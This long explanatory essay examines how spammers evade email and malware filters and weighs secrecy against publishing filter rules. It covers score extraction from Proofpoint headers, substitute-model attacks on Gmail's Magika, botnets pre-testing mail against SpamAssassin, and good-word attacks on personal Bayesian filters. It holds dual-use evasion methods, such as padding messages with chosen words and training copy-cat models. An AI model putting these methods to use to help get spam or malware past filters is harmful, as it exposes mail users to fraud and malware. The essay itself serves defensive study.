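In September 2019, security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers showed at the hacker conference DerbyCon that they had made a copy of Proofpoint's scoring system. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes their published code as a way to attack the system by "stealing scored datasets" and training a "copy-cat model" on them.

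Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into a header, a line of technical information that travels with an email. Attackers could collect these scores without a mailbox behind the filter by writing to addresses that didn't exist. On some customers' systems, the filter scored such a message and passed it on to the customer's own mail server. That server found no such recipient and sent back a bounce message with the scores still in the header.

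PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* describes how researchers used the scores in Proofpoint's email headers. They used simple correlations to choose one score, "mlxlogscore", which generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer mail. They then trained a neural network to predict it from the words in each email, ignoring their order, and searched this copy of the scoring system for influential words. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" improved the score, while "software", "99" and "unsub" made it worse. A spammer might have guessed the effect of "unsub" but is unlikely to have guessed that of "tyson". Finally, the researchers used what they had learned to write malicious emails that got favorable scores from the real system.

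MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the entry for this flaw in the public list of software vulnerabilities, gives the same account of how an attacker could use the copy. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much the flaw mattered, rating its severity 3.7, or "low". According to the company, mlxlogscore was only an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam, and the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. The vast majority of customers also ran a newer engine that scored mail differently for each recipient, which Proofpoint said made it immune to this kind of copying.

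Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its point about the interim score is fair, because a better score from one part of the system doesn't guarantee delivery. The case is good evidence that outsiders could copy a commercial filter's scoring, but weaker evidence that a spammer could have used the copy for a large mailing.

The Proofpoint case also suggests that the score is one of the easier secrets to keep. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for nonexistent recipients before it reached their servers, and told them they could remove the header containing the score without making the filter less effective. The main drawback would be that administrators could no longer use the header to see how the filter had scored a message.

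### Testing against a substitute

A spammer who can't see any scores can still train a substitute, a separate filter built to behave like the hidden one. The spammer edits an advertisement until it passes the substitute, then sends it to real users. This can work because filters trained on similar mail tend to treat the same words as signs of spam and so make the same mistakes.

Barreno and colleagues describe an early attack that uses a substitute filter, John Graham-Cumming's "Bayes vs. Bayes" from 2004. The attacker trains a second statistical filter on feedback from the first and uses it to find words that get spam through. A substitute that needs no feedback is a bigger threat to secrecy. A spammer who can build one entirely from public mail sends nothing to the hidden filter until the spam is finished, so limiting the number of tests doesn't help.

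*FRAME* (2025), a method for rating the risks of attacks on machine learning, assesses attacks that use a substitute model to target an email malware classifier. It gives a substitute trained on similar public data a slightly higher risk score (6.9) than one trained on the classifier's real training data (6.5). The real data would produce a more faithful copy but is harder to get. These ratings don't measure how often such attacks work.

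*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measures how easily an attacker can fool part of Gmail's malware detection when the model is public. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the types of some attached files, so that it can send each file to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika, including its weights, and was using the same version in Gmail. The researchers looked for small changes that would make Magika mistake one type of file for another. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases, even when the altered file still had to work. With Gmail's permission, they sent a malicious PDF through the live service to another account of their own.

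They then tested what Google would gain by keeping parts of the model secret, assuming attackers had the public version and similar training data.

| What Google keeps secret | What the attackers train | How often Magika gets the file type wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | At least 90%, with 10 bytes changed |
| The weights, after retraining | One substitute | 35%, with 10 bytes changed |
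| The weights, after retraining | Many substitutes | Close to a direct attack |
| Which parts of the file the model reads | Up to 4,096 substitutes | Above 90% |
| An encryption key | 512 substitutes | 20%, with 50 bytes changed |

Keeping the weights secret significantly hindered attackers who had one substitute model, but those who trained many and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once regained most of their lost effectiveness. The same method defeated the secret choice of which bytes to read. Attackers could also narrow down that choice by sending test files and watching how the model classified them, which reduced the training they needed.

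The secret key withstood attacks best. The system uses it to scramble the file's bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, before passing them to the neural network. Attackers can know exactly how the system works, but without the key they train their substitute models on differently scrambled data. The protection comes from a small secret that nobody can reconstruct by collecting similar files, so the design fits Barreno and colleagues' assumption that the algorithm will become public. Google has deployed the defense in Gmail.

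The same method might not work on the text of an email. File types differ in obvious ways, so a network can still tell them apart after light scrambling. More rounds of encryption made Magika much less accurate, and Nasr and colleagues warn that accuracy could suffer more on tasks with subtler patterns. They also found that attacking the protected model directly worked better than attacking substitute models, so the key doesn't solve the problem of attackers querying the model.

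### How well evasions carry over to hidden text filters

The evidence on email text is less precise. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers used a support vector machine filter to find "magic words", then added them to spam aimed at other filters. The words also worked against decision trees, logistic regression, a neural network and a combination of all three, as well as another support vector machine that turned words into features differently. Hiding the algorithm or the features would not have stopped that attack, though the experiment covered only traditional filters, not language models.

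Evasions that an attacker designs on a much simpler substitute can also work against a language model. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested this on eight combinations of model and dataset, with models that sort network traffic. On average, evasions built on logistic regression, a linear method, succeeded 50.5% of the time, and those built on XGBoost, a more elaborate method that combines many decision trees, succeeded 50.1% of the time. On one dataset, the success rate was only 29% to 40%, depending on the substitute.

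An evasion that fools one model sometimes fails against a similar one. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) reports three reworded sentences about bankruptcy that two language models, BERT and ELECTRA, wrongly labeled as positive. ELECTRA's confidence was only 50% to 53%. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, labeled all three correctly. Three sentences are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that success against one hidden model doesn't guarantee success against another.

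An attack built on a substitute model can do much more damage when the substitute closely resembles the target. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, some of which had defenses against such attacks. On one standard set of small pictures, attacks built on undefended substitutes lowered the accuracy of defended models by an average of 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 7 to 9 points for attacks built on defended substitutes.

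Concealing whether they use a defense may gain operators little, though. When Fenaux and colleagues calculated the best strategy for each side, concealment saved the defender at most about one percentage point, and in 7 of 18 comparisons it saved nothing. Using a defended model was usually the defender's best choice, so an attacker could assume the model was defended. Spammers can likewise guess that a filter has any feature most operators would be foolish to leave out.

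A substitute doesn't have to be very reliable if the spammer can also send a few real tests. Suppose half of the versions that pass the substitute would also pass the hidden filter, roughly the average rate in the network traffic experiment. If the versions succeed or fail independently, the spammer needs two tests on average to find one that passes, and the chance that seven in a row fail is below 1%. Versions of the same advertisement will tend to fail together, so the spammer's real odds are worse. But even if only one version in ten got through, the spammer would need about ten tests on average, compared with the 3,000 or so that First-N takes to build its list of good words from nothing.

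## The case for publishing the rules

Spammers can test their mail against SpamAssassin itself, because anyone can download the program with its rules and default scores. The developers have always known this, but they publish the rules anyway, partly because they think secrecy would gain them little. Most of the evidence on whether they are right comes from 2003 to 2011, and none of it compares a published filter with a hidden one under similar conditions.

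### What the developers publish

A SpamAssassin rule is a few lines of plain text that give a name, a pattern and a score. In a 2008 rule update from Apache SpamAssassin, the rule FB_CASINO adds 1.075 points to a message that contains "ca$ino" or a similar disguise. The ordinary spelling doesn't match, so a spammer who reads the rule can avoid it by writing "casino". Another rule, DOS_OE_TO_MX, adds 2.75 points to mail that appears to come from Outlook Express, a program for home users, but arrived directly at the recipient's mail server. Home users normally send mail through their provider's server, so direct delivery suggests an infected computer running a spammer's software.

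Apache SpamAssassin can base a message's score on patterns in the headers and text, a Bayesian filter, public blocklists of senders, and databases where many mail systems share data on current spam. According to the project's *What is SpamAssassin?*, any one of these tests might misjudge a message, but their combined score is "terribly difficult to fool". That claim is less reassuring because spammers can calculate much of the score themselves.

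Spammers can test their mail against SpamAssassin with one command. Arch Linux's copy of the program's manual, *spamassassin run*, describes a test mode that adds a report to a message, and tells the user to pay attention to the score. These tests are free, and no mail provider sees them. Legitimate companies run the same check. Adobe's *SpamAssassin*, a help page for its marketing software, explains how senders can see the points for each rule before they mail their customers.

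### Spammers who tested first

The technology writer John Gruber expected spammers to take advantage of this. But after a few weeks with SpamAssassin, he concluded that smart spammers were "a very rare breed", since the filter had caught 405 of the last week's 450 spam messages (Gruber, 2003). However, Gruber used a threshold of 3.5 instead of the default 5.0. A spammer who adjusted a message until it scored 4.5 would have beaten the default filter but not Gruber's, so these figures don't show how many spammers tested their mail.

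By 2007, at least one spamming service had a built-in filter test. *Inside the "Ron Paul" Spam Botnet* (Stewart, 2007) describes software that investigators obtained from a server controlling the Srizbi botnet, a network of infected computers that sent spam on command. Spammers used the botnet through a web interface called Reactor Mailer, which let them check a message's SpamAssassin score before sending it. *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009) cites an estimate by the security company IronPort that Reactor Mailer sent 60% of the world's spam at its peak, or as many as 80 billion messages a day.

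The most detailed evidence concerns Cutwail, another botnet that its operators rented out to spammers. In August 2010, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues gained access to 16 of its servers, including 13 that gave the infected computers their instructions. Their paper, *The Underground Economy of Spam*, reports that each controlling server ran its own copy of SpamAssassin. The system automatically ran each customer's template for a mailing through the filter, and the customer could adjust the template until it passed.

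So the operators of a major botnet thought the test was worth building in, and their customers needed no technical skill to use it. But Stone-Gross and colleagues don't report how many templates failed at first or whether adjusted templates reached more inboxes.

The delivery records don't show whether testing worked either. Mail servers accepted 30.3% of about 1.7 trillion attempted messages. Invalid addresses accounted for 53.3% of the errors and blocklists for 16.9%, while only 3.5% were notices that a server had flagged the content as spam. That figure might be low because testing worked, or because most filters accepted the spam and then moved it to a spam folder, which wouldn't produce an error.

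Prices on Spamdot.biz, a private forum for spammers, suggest that some filters were harder to beat. Addresses at free services such as Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo sold for about half as much as other addresses. Stone-Gross and colleagues say this was probably because many of these services had more sophisticated filters. Gmail and Hotmail didn't publish their filters, but they also had far more mail to learn from than a small company running SpamAssassin, so we can't tell from the price difference how much secrecy contributed. Secrecy also didn't prevent testing. In *Tumbling Down the Rabbit Hole*, Nunnery, Sinclair and Kang report that the operators of the Waledac botnet sent trial batches to webmail accounts.

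### Why the developers publish anyway

SpamAssassin's developers accept that some spammers monitor their rules, especially phishing gangs, which send fake messages to steal passwords. Their main reply is that many other spammers don't monitor the rules or can't do much about them. SpamAssassin's wiki gives the example of a rule that matches the words "My Wife, Jody", which come from a chain letter already circulating in the 1990s. The rule was public for years but kept matching new spam, because people who forward chain letters copy them word for word.

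Other rules detect traits of the software that sends the spam. Most spammers don't write this software, so they have to wait for its author to fix the problem and release a new version. The developers say this can take several months, and that many spammers keep using old versions for years. In Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, Mason adds that many spammers use pirated copies and can't get updates.

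Publishing a rule shows spammers how much weight a feature carries, but it doesn't make the feature any easier to change, which is what Lowd and Meek's cost formula measures. A spammer can correct "ca$ino" in a few seconds, but one whose software delivers mail directly from infected home computers can't avoid the rule DOS_OE_TO_MX by rewording the advertisement.

The developers also argue that publishing the rules improves them. A rule that looks excellent on one person's mail often shows weaknesses when other people try it. Mason hoped openness would attract newcomers too, after meeting people at a hacker conference who were already studying spam on their own without sharing their findings.

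These are better arguments than the comparison with security through obscurity. An encryption method can be public because its key stays secret. SpamAssassin's default rules have no key, so anyone who has them can calculate the score they give a message. Mason compares publishing rules to publishing software flaws, but developers can often fix a flaw permanently, while a spammer can study the improved rule and evade it too.

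Mason's position was less absolute than the slogan. He thought secrecy could "go a long way" against spam and favored it when it would help convict a spammer. He also mentioned other anti-spam techniques that he declined to discuss on a public page. He pointed out that the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts SpamAssassin, requires its projects to develop in the open. The developers could not have hidden their rules and remained an Apache project, even if the evidence had favored secrecy.

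### How long a published rule lasts

Two people who worked on SpamAssassin's rules gave very different accounts of what happens after publication. In a discussion preserved on the Apache SpamAssassin wiki, Loren Wilton described what happened when someone posted a new rule to the users' mailing list. Mason's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) answered the same concern by following one rule, MIME_BOUND_DD_DIGITS.

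| | Wilton | Mason |
|---|---|---|
| Form of publication | Full text of rules posted to the mailing list | One rule in the public code in May 2004, and in a release that September |
| First effect | About 80% of the effectiveness lost, usually within about 16 hours | Little change for four months |
| Later effect | Virtually useless within a week, with occasional recoveries months later | Slow decline, but still catching a good portion of spam in May 2005 |
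| Evidence given | Experience with the list | Graph of matches from January 2004 to May 2005 |

Wilton noticed that, oddly, rules seemed to become less effective only when someone posted their full text to the mailing list. Rules that anyone could download kept working, and so did rules that people discussed in detail on the list without posting the full text. Perhaps people who wrote spamming software read the list and didn't bother to compare rule files. But people are also most likely to post a rule when a particular kind of spam is flooding in, and a flood may end within days whether or not anyone posts a rule against it. If the spammer later sent the same material again, the rule would seem to recover, as Wilton said some did.

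Mason's example, the rule MIME_BOUND_DD_DIGITS, matched a peculiar format for the line that separates the parts of an email. It caught 17.46% of the spam in the developers' collection and no legitimate mail. Mason chose it to show that certain very successful rules can last, so it isn't evidence of how long a typical rule lasts. The format was also part of the message's structure, which a spammer with pirated software might have been unable to change. Mason also thought spammers probably cared much more about AOL's filters than about SpamAssassin.

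Neither account has a control group. A fair test would take pairs of new rules that catch similar spam, publish one rule from each pair at random and keep the other secret. Without the secret rules for comparison, nobody can tell whether spammers evaded a published rule or moved on to a different mailing. SpamAssassin's developers wrongly assumed that spammers had begun adding random text because of open-source filters, and learned only a year later that the target had been AOL's secret filter.

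Both accounts could still be accurate. Rules about wording might fail within a day because wording is easy to change, while rules about software last for months. Wilton doesn't say which kinds of rules lost their effect, so this is only a guess.

### Six releases and twelve years of spam

A much larger study gives both sides some support. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The messages came from spam traps, addresses that exist only to attract spam. The researchers switched off blocklists and other outside information because they couldn't reconstruct what those sources would have shown at the time.

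The new rules in every release except the newest matched less spam over the years. Version 3.2.0, released in May 2007, matched more rules than any other release on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues concluded that spammers had noticed the new rules and changed tactics.

They also compared how common particular techniques were before and after a release that could detect them.

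| Technique | Spam using it before | Spam using it after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid imitation of an Outlook message ID | 23% | 1% |
| Sender's address ending in numbers | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer with a name typical of a home connection | 1% | 7% |
| Drug names in the sender's name | 1% | 8% |

The table only partly fits the idea that spammers drop whatever is easy to change. They could easily stop writing subjects in capitals, and they mostly did. Sending from home computers was essential to botnets, and it became more common. But the Outlook imitation came from the spamming software, and it nearly disappeared, so the software's developers evidently could fix such things. Drug names would have been easy to remove, though an advertisement has to mention its product somewhere to sell anything.

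The researchers then grouped the messages by which releases caught them. One group made up 36% of the messages. The first three releases caught no more than 7% of it, and the two newest caught at least 99%. This kind of spam still accounted for almost half of the total in 2010, three years after the developers published rules that recognized it. Many spammers either hadn't adapted or didn't need to, perhaps because their intended recipients used other filters. But in another group, which made up 11% of the messages, even the most successful release caught only about a third.

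The study shows that published rules lose effectiveness, but not that publication is the reason. Developers write rules for spam they have already seen, so even a secret set of rules would tend to fit last year's spam best. The study also treats every rule in the oldest release it examined, 2.4.3, as new, although the rule for addresses ending in numbers was already in Apache SpamAssassin 1.5.0. The fall from 19% to 6% therefore doesn't show how spammers reacted when that rule first appeared.

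### What a published filter still keeps private

A spammer's recipients may use a filter that differs from a default copy of SpamAssassin. Each site can train the Bayesian part on its own mail, which outsiders don't have. Administrators can write their own rules and keep them private. They can also change the threshold and the score of any rule for a whole site, and, according to SpamAssassin's manual, individual users can have their own settings. Gruber's threshold of 3.5 was one such private setting, and choosing it required no expertise. These differences don't protect sites that keep the default rules and settings and don't train the filter.

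A spammer who tests a message before mailing it also can't find out what other people will report once the mailing begins. In SpamAssassin 2.63, an old version whose scores appear in Safari Books Online's *Sample Rules*, a match in the shared database Pyzor added 3.451 points when both network tests and the Bayesian filter were on. Matches in two similar databases, DCC and Razor, added 2.169 and 1.511. Suppose a spammer edits the pills advertisement until it scores 2.0 on a private copy of the filter. If the same text later appears in Pyzor, it scores 5.451, and the default filter treats it as spam. Matches in all three databases would add 7.131 points, which is more than the threshold by itself.

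A sending computer's reputation also changes during a mailing. Cutwail's infected computers regularly checked whether they were on public blocklists and reported the results to their controllers. Stone-Gross and colleagues used these reports to work out how quickly the computers became less useful.

| Time after coming online | Computers on at least one blocklist |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12.8% |
| 2 hours | 29.6% |
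| 3 hours | 46.4% |
| 6 hours | 75.3% |
| About 18 hours | 90% |

Cutwail's operators could look up this information as easily as anyone else. It still helped the defense because a spammer can't change a computer's reputation as easily as the wording of a message. The operators had to keep infecting new computers or buying access to them, and computers that weren't yet on a blocklist cost more. Neither publishing the rules nor keeping them secret weakens this protection.

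### Updating instead of hiding

Mason's main answer to spammers who read the rules was to publish new ones quickly. At first, most users got new rules only when they installed a new version of the program, often many months after the previous one. A tool called sa-update lets them download the rules separately. With version 3.3.0 in January 2010, the developers stopped bundling the rules with the program, a change Linux Pro Magazine reported in *SpamAssassin 3.3.0 Splits Off Rules*.

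If Wilton's figure of 16 hours were typical, frequent updates would matter a great deal. A rule that lasted 16 hours would cover two thirds of the time between daily updates, but less than a tenth of the time between weekly ones. Spammers can download the updates too, but they then have to test and change their spam again, and copies they have already sent may reach filters that have the new rules.

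Fast updates are not really an alternative to secrecy, however, because an operator can have both, as Proofpoint did.

A mistake in an Apache SpamAssassin rule shows both the value of quick updates and the limits of public review. The rule was meant to catch messages dated far in the future, but it treated 2010 as too far ahead. On January 1, 2010, it began adding up to 3.6 points to most email, enough to raise a legitimate message's score from 1.5 to 5.1. SpamAssassin published a warning that day, and users could get the correction by running sa-update. The rule had been public since version 3.2.0 came out in May 2007, but that hadn't kept the mistake from harming legitimate mail.

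Apache SpamAssassin is still active. Its latest release, 4.0.2, came out in August 2025, and a later status report from the project describes "low to moderate activity", mostly maintenance. The developers continuously update the rules, using their own contributions and automated tests on mail from volunteers, who supply legitimate messages only in anonymized form. Other open-source filters are also in active development. Rspamd, for example, released version 4.3.0 in November 2026, with fixes for crashes and for two ways of weakening its checks on forged senders (Pogorelec, 2026, *Rspamd 4.3.0 stops forwarded mail from softening DMARC rejects*).

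SpamAssassin's status report lists 32 people with permission to change the code, the most recent of whom joined in March 2024. Others can suggest rules and report problems, but public review helps only if enough people do so.

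## The case for giving each user a different filter

A spammer who downloads SpamAssassin gets its default rules, but not what the Bayesian part of someone else's copy has learned from that person's mail. Paul Graham wanted filters to rely almost entirely on what they learned from each user's mail. His 2002 proposal gave every user two delete buttons, one for spam and one for everything else, and each deletion would train that user's filter.

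Graham expected three benefits from per-user filters. Each filter would make fewer mistakes, because it would have examples of its user's legitimate mail. Users could decide for themselves what counted as spam. And spammers would find it hard to tune their messages, because one that got past the standard filter new users start with might still be caught by filters that users had trained.

The following January, Graham added that if everyone's filter were different, spammers would have to send a test mailing for each edit, instead of trying it against a copy of the filter on their own computers. He was pessimistic about filters that serve a whole network, because spammers are good at getting past any obstacle that doesn't change and is worth the effort.

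Graham's own filter missed only 4 of about 1,750 spam messages in a month. But the result came from one programmer's mailbox, and Graham acknowledged that spammers hadn't yet made a serious effort to fool statistical filters.

### From one person's mail to a verdict

Graham's filter counts how often each word appears in the user's spam (b) and in the user's legitimate mail (g). If the user has n_b spam messages and n_g legitimate ones, the word's spam probability is

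p = (b / n_b) / (2g / n_g + b / n_b)

Doubling g makes the filter lean toward passing mail. Graham kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave 0.4 to words the filter had rarely or never seen. When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

P is the message's score, and the threshold is 0.9. A word at 0.01 exactly cancels a word at 0.99. Padding a message with neutral words usually has no effect, because they aren't among the fifteen words used to compute the score.

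A short advertisement for pills goes through the filters of two invented users, an office manager and a gardener. Each user has 1,000 legitimate messages and the same 1,000 spam messages.

| Word | Count in spam | Count in manager's legitimate mail | Manager's p | Count in gardener's legitimate mail | Gardener's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pills" | 98 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |
| "prescription" | 54 | 3 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.90 |
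| "click" | 320 | 40 | 0.80 | 40 | 0.80 |
| "meeting" | 10 | 245 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.50 |
| "attached" | 20 | 190 | 0.05 | 15 | 0.40 |
| Score | | | 0.65 | | 0.999 |
| Verdict | | | passed | | blocked |

Without "meeting" and "attached", the advertisement scores about 0.999 with both filters. The two words get it past only the manager's filter, because the manager's mail is full of them. Suppose the spammer replaces them with "compost" and "seedlings", which the gardener's friends use constantly but which have never appeared in the manager's mail. The score falls to 0.15 for the gardener and returns to 0.999 for the manager.

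### What a tested message is worth

If N mailboxes share one filter, a message that passes the test reaches all N. If each mailbox has its own filter, the message reaches only qN, where q is the share of filters that let it through. The table uses Graham's figure of at most 15 replies per million messages and treats it as a rate per delivered message.

| Share of filters that pass the message (q) | Deliveries from 10 million emails | Replies, at most | Emails needed for 10 million deliveries |
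|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 150 | 10 million |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 15 | 100 million |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1.5 | 1 billion |

Email is cheap to send, so if q is 10%, a spammer might make up the loss by sending ten times as many messages, given enough addresses. The spammer could also send several versions of the message. In the example, sending both the office version and the gardening version would reach both people, but the spammer would have to send each of them two emails. Sending several versions gets expensive if the spammer needs a new one for every small group of recipients.

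Having many filters doesn't by itself make q small. If ten million separately trained filters all count "meeting" as strong evidence that a message is legitimate, a spammer can treat them much like a single filter.

### Learning one person's good words

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the Bayesian filter POPFile, presented two attacks on it at the MIT Spam Conference in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) summarizes the results. The first attack added random words to a short spam message without feedback, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. At that rate, a mailing of 10 million would reach 4,000 inboxes.

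Coding Horror's *POPFile vs. POPFile* describes the second attack, in which an "evil" POPFile used feedback to beat a good one. Each message contained random words and a web bug, a remote image that loads from the sender's server when someone opens the message. Whenever a message got through, Graham-Cumming used its random words to train the evil POPFile, a second Bayesian filter. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this produced a small set of words that could get spam past the first filter.

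The words that worked were peculiar to the target. Peters (2004), who worked on SpamBayes, another Bayesian filter, discussed the experiment in the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker*. He suggested that "Berkshire" and "Marriott" might have worked because Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. "Berkshire" was not a good word for Peters himself.

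This supports Graham's claim that testing against individual filters is too slow. Repeating the attack on 10 million people would take 100 billion test messages, while Reactor Mailer sent no more than about 80 billion messages a day at its peak. The spammer would get about 150 replies in return. The attack also fails if the recipient's email program doesn't load remote images.

A spammer can find some personal words with less effort by looking up the recipient. Peters had occasionally seen spam disguised as a reply to something the recipient had posted on a public mailing list, with the whole original message quoted underneath. The recipient's own words got it through the filter. But Peters thought people who opened such a reply and found an advertisement would be more likely to get angry than to buy anything.

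Graham-Cumming also tried collecting uncommon words that appeared near his email address online. About 40% of them were purely good words for his filter. They worked less well than the words from the 10,000 messages, but finding them required no test mail.

In 2004, tailoring each message cost far more than sending everyone the same text. Graham observed in *So Far, So Good* that spamming software could insert random words, but that rewriting the pitch in less spammy language "would take AI". Language models can now do this, and they can also adapt the text to what a recipient has posted publicly. This probably weakens personal filters most for people who have written a lot online. Spammers still have to guess what other people's filters will let through.

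### How many good words people share

In a December 2002 passage that Graham-Cumming quotes, Graham argued that the most useful good words are the names of a person's friends and family and the terms the person uses at work. These words differ for each recipient, and spammers couldn't know them.

The formula for p suggests that this is only partly right. It compares a user's legitimate mail with their spam, and many people receive much the same spam. A word that spammers seldom use will be a good word for anyone whose legitimate mail contains it. Graham gives "though", "tonight" and "apparently" as examples of words rare in spam, and none of them is personal.

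Graham also lists the fifteen words that decided the score of a spam message that got through. The five strongest good words were "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris", a friend's name. Graham thought the message probably wouldn't have passed the filter of someone without that friend or an interest in programming languages. But without those five words, and without "paul" and "graham", the other eight still give a score of about 0.01, because "quite", "various", "managed" and "difficult" were good words too. Another user's filter would have replaced those seven words with others and might have blocked the message, but Graham's list doesn't show that it would.

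Several people tested whether words that everyone uses can get spam past a statistical filter. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, started with a very short advertisement for spyware-removal software. They added between 10 and 400 words from either a dictionary or a list of common English words with the spammy ones removed. For each number of words, they generated 1,000 messages and ran them through the filters SpamBayes and CRM114.

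CRM114 let none of the messages through. SpamBayes, which can label a message good, spam or "unsure", did much worse. With 100 dictionary words added, it labeled none of the 1,000 messages good and 978 unsure. With 100 common words, it labeled 943 good. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement lowered that number only to 735.

Wittel and Wu trained both filters on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections, so neither filter reflected one person's mail. Their test messages also had very little header information, which real filters rely on heavily. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, Meyer (2004) repeated the common-word attack with a similar public collection and then with Meyer's own mail.

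| Common words added | Public mail: labeled good | Public mail: unsure | Meyer's mail: labeled good | Meyer's mail: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 858 | 0 | 59 |
| 50 | 319 | 674 | 0 | 343 |
| 100 | 781 | 219 | 0 | 495 |
| 200 | 986 | 14 | 0 | 613 |
| 400 | 975 | 25 | 0 | 827 |

(Each row covers 1,000 messages.)

Meyer also tried two other ways of choosing which personal messages to train on. Across all three methods, SpamBayes labeled none of the 21,000 test messages as good. With the two other methods, it never labeled more than 294 in 1,000 as unsure.

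This is the most direct evidence that training on one person's mail can defeat a list of common words. But it comes from a single mailbox, and the comparison isn't entirely fair. Before Meyer added any words, the advertisement scored 0.998 with the personal mail but only 0.93 with the public mail, so the words didn't have to lower the score as much with the public mail. The "unsure" messages are also hard to count, because a user who checks that folder every day will see the advertisement.

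In the same discussion, Epler (2004) looked up the 100 most common English words in a personal SpamBayes database. Some were strong signs of spam, probably because spammers were already padding their mail with ordinary words, and few were more than weak signs of legitimate mail. The filters that Lowd and Meek trained on mail from many Hotmail users were also hard to beat with common words. A spammer would have needed between 845 and 2,110 common words to get half of the blocked spam through, depending on the filter and the source of the words. Words that were common in English but rare in spam worked far better.

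People share a vocabulary. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) looked for 1,000 common English words in a public collection of 2,893 emails. They found 982 of them, which made up 43% of the text. But a common word won't help spam get past a filter if it appears as often in spam as in legitimate mail.

Stern and colleagues then added 100 of these words to the body of every spam message in the collection, and used the altered messages to train and test a naive Bayes filter. The filter blocked all the spam, but the number of legitimate messages it blocked rose from roughly 87 to 235 out of 2,412 (calculated from their percentages). So spammers who overuse shared words can damage personal filters without getting past them, though Stern and colleagues thought this would require all the biggest spammers to cooperate.

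Their proposed remedy was to give less influence to words that a stranger could guess. The filter would move the probabilities of those words toward 0.5 and would not change those of words that only someone close to the user would know. Users' good words would then differ more from one another, as Graham wanted, but the filter would have less evidence for judging a message from a stranger.

None of these experiments measured q. Measuring it would require tuning a message to one person's filter and then running it through the filters of a few hundred other people. q probably varies a great deal with what the spammer is selling. The spam that gave Graham the most trouble in 2003 included offers of contract programming from companies in Bulgaria, because they used the same words as a programmer's real mail. An advertisement aimed at one profession naturally contains that profession's good words,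 so it will most easily pass the filters of the people most likely to want the product. Advertisements for pills don't have this advantage with most recipients.

### Users who label little or nothing

A personal filter learns from mail its user has labeled, and most people label little. Lowd and Meek trained shared filters because each Hotmail volunteer had labeled only a small number of messages. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues found in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (2009) that a few users at Yahoo labeled a lot of mail and a great many labeled little or none. They called the performance of purely personal filters "abysmal" for many users. A new user has no labeled mail, so a purely personal filter would have nothing to learn from.

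Storage was the other problem. A test collection of Yahoo mail from about 400,000 users contained 40 million different words. Storing a separate weight for each word for each user would take 16 trillion weights, or 64 terabytes at four bytes each. Yahoo Mail itself had hundreds of millions of users, and the filter would have to load the recipient's weights each time a message arrived.

The Yahoo researchers' answer was to give each user a combination of a shared filter and a personal one. If w₀ holds the shared weights and w_u the personal weights of user u, the score of message x is

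score = (w₀ + w_u) · x

In Attenberg and colleagues' example, a user named Barney likes receiving mail about Viagra. The filter turns each word in his mail into two features, such as "viagra" and "BARNEY_viagra". If the first has a weight of +2.0, learned from everybody's mail, and the second has a weight of −2.5, learned from Barney's, the word adds 2.0 to the score of a message sent to most people but subtracts 0.5 from the score of a message sent to Barney.

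To save space, the filter uses feature hashing instead of keeping a list of these features. A fixed formula assigns each feature to one of a limited number of slots, and all features in a slot share one weight. A second formula gives each feature a plus or minus sign, so that the effects of unrelated features in the same slot tend to cancel out. Sharing slots does little harm as long as there are enough of them, because most features never affect whether the filter marks a message as spam.

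In *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (2009), Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues tested the design on 3.2 million emails from 433,167 Yahoo users. They trained it on ten days of mail, tested it on the next four, and set the threshold so that 1% of legitimate mail went to spam. With about 4 million slots, the combined filter let through 30% less spam than a shared filter alone. The reduction reached 65% for users who had labeled the most mail.

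Users who had labeled nothing also got almost 20% less spam. Weinberger and colleagues explained that people disagree about what counts as spam, especially newsletters and business mail. The personal weights account for those disagreements, so they distort the shared weights less. Personal weights can also prevent some of the damage when spammers open accounts and label their own mail as legitimate to mislead the filter. Attenberg and colleagues simulated malicious users by randomly labeling the mail of 20% or 40% of the users in a public collection. They considered random labels harder to handle than consistently false ones, which a personal filter could learn to reverse. With enough slots, the combined filter clearly beat the shared one.

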